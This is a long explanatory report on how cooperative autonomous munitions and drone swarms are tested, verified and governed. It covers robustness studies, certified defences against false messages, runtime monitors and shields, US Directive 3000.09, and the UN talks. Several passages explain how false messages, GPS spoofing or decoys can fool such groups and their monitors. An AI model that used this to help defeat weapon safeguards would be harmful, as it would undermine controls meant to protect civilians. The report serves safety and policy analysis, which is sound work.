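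The best evidence on whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another comes from Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 82,620 experiments in simulators of robotic hands, groups of quadcopters, traffic lights and power grids. The experiments covered every combination of 18 tasks, 34 trained versions of the software, five random starts and 27 test conditions. One condition had no disturbance, and the other 26 tested 13 kinds of disturbance in two ways each. The study defined robustness as how well the agents performed during the disturbance, and resilience as how well they recovered after it stopped.

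Agents that cooperated well in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to false observations was a poor predictor of robustness to corrupted actions or to changes in the environment. Robustness to a small disturbance of every agent also did not predict robustness to a large disturbance of one. A group of munitions that copes with small navigation errors in every member may therefore still fail when one member has a large error, so engineers would have to test both cases.

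By choosing the best ordinary training settings for each task, Li and colleagues improved robustness by about 35 per cent and resilience by about 60 per cent on average, without any special defence. Giving all agents the same network reduced both on average, but much of the harm came from tasks whose agents needed different strategies. A further analysis favoured sharing a network when the agents are of the same type, as identical munitions are.

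### Searching for failures

Engineers can also search for situations in which a trained group fails. Random testing is inefficient because the group easily handles most of the situations tested. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a way to pick out situations that may cause failures before running them.

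DisQ works on agents that estimate the total score they can still earn from their current position. Since teammates share one score, their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent estimates 100 and another estimates 20, at least one of them is wrong, and they may be about to work against each other. DisQ compares the estimates at a possible starting position and runs the simulation only if the gap is unusually large.

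In one game, an agent that can speak but not move has to guide another to the right landmark. Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 runs, a rate of 5 per cent. DisQ, combined with a program that bred new starting positions from the ones with the worst results, found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, a rate of 23 per cent. When both agents ran the same network, the combined method raised the rate from 5 to 18 per cent.

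In a game about covering landmarks, with three agents sharing a network, one version of DisQ did worse than random testing, selecting easier situations. DisQ also checks only the starting position, so it can miss a disagreement that develops later. The tests covered teams of two to five agents. A "failure" was a score about as bad as the worst 5 per cent under random testing, which may be disappointing rather than dangerous.

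Testing can reveal failures, but a test that finds none is only weak evidence that the agents are robust. The 23 per cent figure does not estimate how often the agents fail in normal use, because DisQ selected suspicious cases by design. Engineers who want a statistical bound on the failure rate need a representative sample of cases.

Fair sampling is harder when a policy has a memory, because its decision depends on both past and current observations. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that counting exactly how many possible memories lead to a bad action is #P-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it and there probably isn't one. Their method instead samples memories, uses a trained classifier to reject those that could not arise in practice, and estimates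 what share of the rest would cause a bad action, with a stated margin of error and confidence level.

Marzari and Marchesini assess a team by checking each agent separately and reporting the worst result. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can understate the team's overall risk. If each of six agents has a 1 per cent chance of a bad action, the reported figure is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one acts badly could be as high as 6 per cent. Separate checks also miss actions that are harmful only in combination, such as two vehicles choosing the same task.

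### A vote among small sets of messages

Adversarial training prepares a policy for particular false messages. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that works whatever the false messages contain, as long as there are few enough of them.

One method trains a policy to decide using the agent's own observations and a small random subset of the messages it receives. In use, the agent runs this policy on every subset of that size. It then picks the most common result if it is choosing between separate actions, such as which task to take, or the median if it is choosing a quantity, such as a speed.

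A false message can influence only the subsets that contain it. Suppose an agent receives nine messages, two of which are false. The seven true messages form 21 of the 36 possible pairs, and the other 15 contain at least one false message.

| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | Clean subsets | Share that is clean | Votes needed to certify an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 3 |
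| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 16 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% | 50 |

For quantities, Sun and colleagues require more than half the subsets to be clean. The median then lies between the lowest and highest clean results, however extreme the false messages are. In this example, only subsets of one or two messages meet the condition.

For separate actions, the condition is that the winning action gets more votes than there are subsets containing a false message. With pairs, the two false messages can influence at most 15 votes, so if an action gets 16, at least one clean pair must have chosen it. With subsets of three, an action needs 50 votes but there are only 35 clean subsets, so the agent can certify the action only if at least 15 contaminated subsets also vote for it.

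The agent can check this condition every time it makes a decision, but meeting it does not guarantee that the decision is the same as it would have been without the false messages. A strict robustness certificate would guarantee that. Suppose that 12 of the 21 clean pairs vote for task 1 and nine for task 2, and the false messages turn all 15 contaminated pairs towards task 2. Task 2 wins by 24 votes to 12. The certificate is valid because 24 is more than 15, which means that some votes for task 2 came from clean pairs, but the false messages have still reversed the decision.

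The median has a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving. If the clean subsets give speeds of 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. But suppose a vehicle has to steer around an obstacle, and the output is "left" for 11 clean pairs, "right" for the other 10 and "straight on" for all 15 contaminated pairs. The median is then "straight on", and the vehicle hits the obstacle.

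The defence worked well in simulation. Sun and colleagues tested it on nine agents that gathered food and ten that managed stock for shops, using subsets of two messages. With one or two false messages, the defended agents scored about as well as with none. With three, more than the theory covers, they still did better than undefended agents. Adversarially trained agents did no better than undefended ones, and under the strongest attacks both sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

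A policy that can use only two messages at a time may miss something that would be obvious from all nine. The restriction is tighter in small groups. A member of a group of six receives five messages. If one is false, it can use pairs of messages, six out of ten of which include no false one. If two are false, it has to consider each message alone. A member of a group of three receives only two messages, so it cannot tolerate any false ones.

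Sun and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the messages are false, which they justify by the effort an attacker would need to control each channel. That is reasonable for hacking, but a decoy that fools most of the group's sensors at once can break the assumption without any hacking.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended certificates to the whole team. Certifying several agents together is difficult because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up as the team grows. Their method limits the expected share of wrong certificates, taking account of how much each agent matters. It also searches for a lower bound on the team's score, since changing one agent's action may make little difference to the result. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented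 Adversarial Training* (2025) lists the subset method among existing defences but returns to adversarial training, so its results are test scores rather than proofs.

### Proofs about a whole flight

Certifying each decision does not guarantee a safe flight. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe situation, because small errors build up and each action changes what the policy observes next. Sun and colleagues partly address this. If their voting condition holds at every step, the agent's total score cannot fall below the worst it could have earned using clean subsets alone, though that score may be poor.

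Ideally, designers would find a provably optimal policy against an enemy who falsifies observations. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for one agent and one adversary in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. The adversary knows the true situation and chooses what the agent observes from a limited set of plausible alternatives. The agent can remember all its past observations and use them to detect the deception.

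There is a proof that in some cases no single policy is best from every starting situation, even if it has a perfect memory. A designer therefore has to assume how likely each starting situation is and find the best policy for that mixture. An existing program for this narrower problem calculates a nearly optimal policy and a range that must contain the best achievable score.

Memory can help either the agent or its adversary. In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, the agent's value was 0.857 with no adversary, 0.759 with an adversary when neither had memory, and 0.817 when both did. Memory therefore helped the agent detect some of the deception. In a small game that the researchers designed, memory reduced the agent's value from 0.25 to zero.

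The largest random problem solved had 3.1 million states but only ten decisions in a row, and took about 37 minutes on a laptop. Every two extra decisions made the calculation 20 to 30 times longer. At that rate, 12 decisions would take at least half a day and 14 at least ten days. Some problems are easier. Freeway, with 12 decisions, took about two seconds because the program could merge many situations that led to the same behaviour. But a munition that decides several times a second makes ten decisions in the first few seconds of flight. The theory also doesn't yet cover a team of munitions.

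Formal verification means trying to prove that an existing policy has a stated property. The simplest kind examines one decision. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The engineers define every sensor reading that the robot might receive in that position, allowing for a certain amount of noise, and ask a program to prove that none of them makes the robot drive forward.

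One type of program searches for a reading that breaks the rule. It can give an exact answer, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Another type calculates the range of each number as it passes through the network, which is faster but often too cautious. Suppose the network calculates the same quantity twice, getting a result between 0 and 1, and subtracts one result from the other. The true difference is always 0, but a program that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −1 to 1. In a large network, these overestimates accumulate until the program can't prove anything useful. Verifying a whole journey also requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and the overestimates accumulate further with each time step.

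The number of possible situations multiplies when several agents communicate. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, addressed this by verifying a simpler copy of the policy. They trained simulated drones to find three stationary targets on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with 128 possible messages. They built decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the networks controlling the drones. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time.

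A program called PRISM then checked 18 properties of the trees. The five-drone team satisfied 16 of them, including all five about safety. For example, the calculated chance of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. The check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

But the drones would run the networks, not the trees, and the mathematical bound on the difference is too loose to be useful. The tree and the network disagree in 2.1 per cent of decisions, and each flight has up to 200 steps. In the worst case, every disagreement adds to the risk of collision, so the bound on the network's collision risk is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, when a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Proving that the risk was below 1 per cent would require the tree and the network to disagree no more than about once in 28,000 decisions.

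Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and instead rely on 10,000 simulated flights of the original networks, in which the collision rate was 0.2 per cent. This is good evidence, but it is a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

The method also checks collisions between two drones at a time and adds up the risks for all the pairs, using estimates of how the other drones behave. For seven drones the total was 0.41 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add as much as 1.68 percentage points. That would bring the total to 2.09 per cent, more than twice the limit, although they write that it would still be well below the limit. They also expect the total to exceed 1 per cent with ten drones, even if each pair is safe. All these results assume that the drones start at random positions, whereas munitions from one aircraft start close together.

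Designers have two reasons to prefer a small message vocabulary. Policies with a fixed set of 128 messages were easier to imitate and verify than policies that exchanged lists of continuous numbers, where the trees built to imitate the networks matched them only 85 to 86 per cent of the time. A small vocabulary also made messages harder to corrupt in most of the games described in the previous section.

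### Simple limits around a complicated policy

If a network is too complicated to verify, engineers can add a short program, called a monitor or shield, that checks each action the network outputs against fixed limits. If the action would break a limit, the monitor blocks it, substitutes a permitted one or switches to a safe mode. The proof then has to cover the monitor and how the vehicle moves, but not the network.

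For example, a survey drone might have to stay inside a boundary. It flies at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. It travels another 10 metres if the monitor takes half a second to react, and its position estimate may be wrong by 15 metres. If the monitor makes the drone stop whenever it appears to be within 75 metres of the boundary, the drone will never cross it, whatever the network outputs.

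This proof covers the whole flight, and it would remain valid if engineers retrained the network or an enemy found an input that made the network fail. But it depends on those three numbers. A strong tailwind could lengthen the stopping distance. An enemy who spoofs satellite navigation could shift the drone's position estimate by 200 metres, and the monitor would then let the drone cross the boundary while every check passed.

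The system must also have a safe mode. The survey drone can hover, but a glide bomb cannot, so its monitor may have to send it to a safe point long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

The most useful limits for a group are those each member can check alone. If every drone stays inside a set boundary, so does the group, even when jamming has cut all the links. Drones with separate altitude bands can't collide as long as each stays in its band. But a drone can obey a rule that no two drones may take the same task only if it has up-to-date information about the others.

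A playbook like Golden Horde's is also a limit of this kind. It could guarantee that a learned policy uses only the plays in the playbook, but not that it chooses the right play for the situation.

Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small problems with a limited number of distinct situations. For continuous movement, engineers can use a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays above zero as long as the vehicle is safe. The monitor allows only actions that keep the value above zero. This gives strong guarantees when engineers can derive the formula from the laws of motion, but a formula learned from data is another neural network that needs verifying.

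Limits can also be too strict. A monitor that always sends every munition to a safe point would satisfy almost any safety rule, but it would make the weapon useless. If the monitor switches to safe mode whenever the munitions' reports disagree, an enemy can defeat the group by creating disagreements, which is often easier than steering the group to a chosen target. A looser monitor is harder to exploit this way, but it permits more mistakes.

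### Identifying the target correctly

None of these methods proves that a munition has identified its target correctly. A monitor can check that a target's reported position is inside the permitted area, that its label is on the approved list and that the recognition software gave it a high score. But the monitor gets the label from the software it is supposed to check, so a misidentified target can pass all three checks.

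Robust behaviour is hard to guarantee partly because some requirements are hard to define. Engineers can express "stay inside the boundary" as a condition on a few numbers. But to prove that software never mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, they would need a mathematical definition of every image that shows an ambulance, from every angle and in all weathers, including ambulances half hidden by trees or covered in mud. Nobody can write such a definition. Engineers can measure the error rate on thousands of labelled pictures, but this gives a statistical bound that holds only for similar pictures.

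A robustness certificate doesn't guarantee that the software has identified an object correctly. If the software labels an ambulance "truck", a program may be able to prove that it would keep doing so under any small change to the image. The certificate would be mathematically correct, and so would a certificate for the group's vote if most members had made the same mistake.

More sensors can help, since a decoy that looks like a truck may not be as warm as one. But the improvement depends on how often the sensors fail together, which engineers have to estimate from tests. Alternatively, a person can choose the target before launch, so the monitor only has to check that the munition is heading for the approved coordinates. This is much easier to prove, but the munition would still pass the check if the truck had driven away and a bus had parked in its place.

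## What do the rules require, and can testing show it?

Nobody can prove that a munition will identify its targets correctly, so armed forces must decide how much evidence they need before using a group of them. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban any weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it lays out requirements for weapons with autonomy.

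### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force, but it does not define this phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the UN that the phrase is deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, so an operator who picks four trucks and lets four bombs divide them up may have exercised enough judgment before launch.

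The other requirements are more specific. Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers also have to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is a particular concern with groups of weapons. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or request input from an operator. Designers have to match the protection against tampering and cyber-attack to the harm an intruder could do, and any AI has to withstand spoofing.

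The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it gives no number. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences, such as those that protect a base or ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

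Classification determines how much scrutiny a group of munitions gets. AFRL called Golden Horde's bombs semi-autonomous, and weapons in that category need testing and a legal review but no senior approval. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any cooperative munition has gone through the senior review.

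### The rule for a lost link

The 2012 version had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If such a weapon lost its communications, it was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 version does not contain this rule.

Much of its effect remains, however. The exemption from senior approval covers only weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. A munition that searches for its own target as a fallback has such a mode, even if its designers expect it to be used rarely. The requirement to stop or ask an operator also applies. A jammed munition can't ask, so it must stop unless it can still reach an approved target within the limits its commander set.

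The old rule was easier to test, because engineers could switch off the radio and see whether the weapon attacked anything new. Under the 2023 version, reviewers have to examine every fallback behaviour and decide whether it amounts to choosing a target.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year to keep up with advances in AI. Its stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI.

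A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might increase the risks to American forces. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, for example by introducing a false target report into a group of munitions.

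Gallego asked what safeguards the new directive would contain and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest available, and it is unclear what will change. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued with its plans to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed weapons is due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027.

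Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill from a U.S. Senate committee that would write the existing review process into law. The bill would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses. A House committee's draft left more of the details to the Pentagon.

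Some of the Senate committee's requirements would be hard for munitions to meet. A munition that hits its target destroys its own records, so it would have to transmit them first, over a link that carries little data. Manual control also needs a link, which an enemy may jam.

### Who selected the target?

When a group reassigns targets in flight, a munition may receive its target from another munition. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the munition that passed on the target is not an operator. How the published definitions apply depends on whether a person had already selected that target. The table applies them to five cases.

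| What happens | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| An operator picks four trucks, and four bombs divide them up | Semi-autonomous |
| The defences shoot down one bomb, and another takes over its truck | Semi-autonomous |
| A person on the ground picks a new target and sends it to the group | Semi-autonomous |
| An operator picks a tank formation, which scatters, and the group hunts the tanks one by one | Unclear |
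| One munition finds a new truck of an approved type, and the group sends another to attack it | Autonomous |

The first three cases are fairly clear because semi-autonomous weapons may decide when to fire and how to prioritise the targets an operator has selected. In the last case, the operator approved only a type of truck, which is too general to count as a selected target.

The last case also shows why it matters whether the group counts as one weapon. Considered alone, the first munition looks like a scout because it finds the truck but doesn't attack it, and the second looks like an ordinary guided missile because it attacks a position it received by radio. Together, they select and attack a target without an operator, and reviewers who assessed each munition separately could miss that autonomy.

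The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which is one or more weapons together with the equipment and people needed to use them. Reviewers can therefore treat a group of munitions as one system, but they don't have to. If they do, a further problem is that the group can change in size or gain members from another aircraft. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. That list doesn't include the number of members, although 11 munitions may behave differently from six.

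### Two proposals for the new definitions

In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 think-tank paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. They would apply the term "autonomous weapons system" to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere.

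Bondar and Mande are mainly concerned about software that coordinates large numbers of drones. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now combines information from drones, satellites, sound detectors and civilians' reports. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to choose targets and weapons itself. Reviewers who examined only the drones would then miss the program that made those choices.

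This proposal works well for a group with a central commander. But in a leaderless group like Golden Horde, every munition runs a copy of the commanding software, and the decision results from the messages between the copies, so reviewers would have to examine the copies running together. The proposal may also be too broad. It would cover any military AI agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that only ranks intelligence reports.

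Just Security's article recommends tightening the definitions in the Pentagon's directive without overhauling it completely. The Pentagon should specify how narrowly an operator has to define a group of targets, and clarify how the directive applies to AI agents that plan operations or advise commanders. According to the article, weapons may become parts of a larger network of machines, which would make rules written for single weapons harder to apply.

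The two proposals therefore overlap more than their titles suggest, but they address different gaps. Bondar and Mande's definition would bring more software under review without settling whether a tank that has left its formation is still a target the operator selected. This second gap is more urgent for cooperative munitions, because their software is already part of a weapon the directive covers, while targets can move at any time after launch.

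It is also unclear who is responsible when a group attacks the wrong target. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to take appropriate care. For a group, they may include the planner who loaded the targets, the commander who approved the plays and the officials who accepted the test results. According to Just Security, if a tank formation scatters and the group then attacks unlawfully, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

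A commander who knew that the group might search for scattered tanks accepted that risk by launching it. But it is harder to blame a commander for a flaw in a learned policy that months of testing failed to reveal. In that case it makes more sense to ask whether the officials who approved the weapon had enough evidence.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. United Nations (2025) documents show that the convention's expert group was to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group agreed on a set of elements before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting.

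In June, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked countries to use the conference to start negotiating a new protocol (ICRC, 2026). The conference instead ended in Geneva on November 21 with a weaker compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

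Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and argued that existing law covers these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts.

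The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Countries that wanted strong rules, including Austria and Brazil, made concessions in the final hours because they feared ending up with nothing.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have to draft an instrument rather than just list its elements, but the countries most likely to use cooperative munitions have not agreed to be bound by it. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the countries that joined it. The UN usually describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. That description doesn't specify whether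 several munitions can do this together, so the drafters will also have to address groups of munitions.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many countries are legally required to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a country studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. Britain and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

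Article 36 also covers a new "means or method of warfare". This wording matters because an air force might add cooperation to an old bomb with a software update. The bomb would have the same appearance and warhead, but having bombs reassign targets among themselves is arguably a new method. The American rule is clearer here because it refers to modifications.

Each country conducts its own Article 36 reviews and doesn't have to publish them. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, so the lawyers need engineers to tell them how often a group of munitions attacks the wrong object, and under what conditions. Engineers can't determine this by testing the munitions only one at a time.

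### What 300 successful trials show

A group that fails in 1 per cent of its missions has about a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. If a group does complete 300 such trials without a failure, its failure rate is therefore at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, this upper bound is 3 divided by the number of trials.

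| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | Above 78% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 50 | Above 5.8% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

After engineers fixed the loading mistake, Golden Horde's bombs succeeded in both of their remaining flights. Treated as two trials, these flights rule out only a failure rate above 78 per cent. If one trial fails, engineers need more trials, 473 in total, to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

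A trial here means a flight by the whole group. Fifty flights of six munitions use 300 munitions but count as only 50 trials, because a flaw in the shared software can make all six fail together. Three hundred flights would take 1,800 munitions. At the price of a LUCAS drone, that would cost $63 million if every drone were destroyed, though engineers can reuse drones that don't carry out a real strike.

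The trials also have to cover different conditions. If engineers divide 300 flights equally among ten combinations of weather, terrain and jamming, they get 30 flights in each. Even if no flight fails, the failure rate under the worst combination could be over 9 per cent.

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on what the failures are. At that rate, a military that launches 1,000 groups could expect ten failures. Losing ten groups in empty fields is minor, but having ten attack ambulances is a disaster. Engineers would need to count these failures separately and set a much stricter limit for the second kind. Showing that the weapons meet that limit would take far more trials.

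### Updates and new opponents

Test results apply only to the version of the software that engineers tested. Under the directive, any change after a weapon's first operational tests requires further testing to check that critical safety features still work, and new or revised "operating states" get additional tests. Limiting the additional tests to those states is a sensible way to save effort with scripted software, because engineers can trace what an update affects. This is harder with a retrained policy, which may keep the same states, such as searching, approaching and attacking, yet behave differently in all of them.

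The directive also requires evidence that an autonomous weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is useful when a flaw is discovered during a war, but each correction changes the software, so earlier test results provide weaker evidence about the new version. If a military updated its munitions every month and wanted 300 new trials each time, it would have to run about ten a day.

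Test results may not hold against a new opponent, even if the software hasn't changed. If engineers ran all 300 trials against one type of jammer, the results don't show how the group would cope with another. Kyiv's network of jammers against Russian mesh radios reportedly took a few weeks to build, so a group could pass a year of testing and then face a defence that didn't exist when the testing began.

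In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) argue that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can assess it. Both have run the Pentagon's independent test office. As examples of the faster pace, they cite the US Navy's 2024 update of the combat software on its Aegis warships at sea, and contracts for some drone prototypes that the Pentagon awarded within 110 days instead of the usual 12 to 18 months. They warn that one bad software update can cause failures to cascade through a network of connected weapons.

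Schmidt and Guertin propose more simulation, AI tools that generate test cases, and continued independent oversight, rather than a return to the old pace. They would also let validated results from development count towards the final operational assessment, so that engineers don't have to repeat every test. They caution that simulations have to match reality and can't fully replace real trials.

Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

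### Testing a swarm in 90 days

The Pentagon wants its Swarm Forge competition, in which Auterion's drones destroyed inflatable tanks, to produce validated swarm packages ready to hand over to the armed forces within 90 days. If validation meant 300 real flights by the whole group, engineers would have to run more than three a day from the first day, with no time to build the system or fix anything. A 90-day programme therefore has to rely heavily on simulation, reuse earlier results or accept a much looser limit on the failure rate.

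A few dozen test flights may be enough if little in the package is new. A group that uses tested drones, a familiar radio and a short playbook, for example, may only need to show that the parts work together. So few flights are much harder to justify for a newly trained policy that chooses targets, because thirty successful flights could not rule out that the policy fails one time in 11.

### Too fast or too late?

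The main danger of speed is that errors can spread before anyone can stop them. A false report may reach every member of a group in under a second. If an operator needs 15 seconds to notice the problem and order an abort, a missile flying at 250 metres per second travels 3.75 kilometres in that time. MBDA's Orchestrike is designed to reassign targets as late as about 20 seconds before impact, which would leave that operator about 5 seconds to spare if the link works. A faulty update can do wider damage, because it can put the same flaw in every munition in an arsenal before any are launched.

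Fielding weapons too late is also risky. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that a strike by one small drone can require three to six people to carry out. An army that can coordinate its drones with software could launch far more of them with the same number of soldiers. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some American defence leaders think the country may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

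The evidence for this urgency is mixed. Bondar and Mande write in one place that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, and in another that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish. They also recommend that the United States gain its experience in training and exercises, where mistakes do less harm than in combat. If engineers record the results properly, those exercises can supply many of the trials needed for testing, so part of their proposal would satisfy both sides.

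Slow testing doesn't guarantee safety either. When jammers and decoys change every few weeks, the results of a two-year test programme may be out of date before the weapon enters service. In the meantime, the force keeps using older weapons that also miss their targets and kill civilians, so a new system needs to be compared with them rather than with a perfect weapon.

Engineers can reduce the conflict by updating some parts of the software less often than others. They could spend a long time testing the boundaries, the list of approved targets and the monitor that enforces them, and then rarely change these parts, while updating the policy that operates within those limits more often. They could also release each update to a few munitions first. A flaw might then ruin one attack instead of affecting the whole arsenal, provided that munitions running the old and new versions can still process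 each other's messages.
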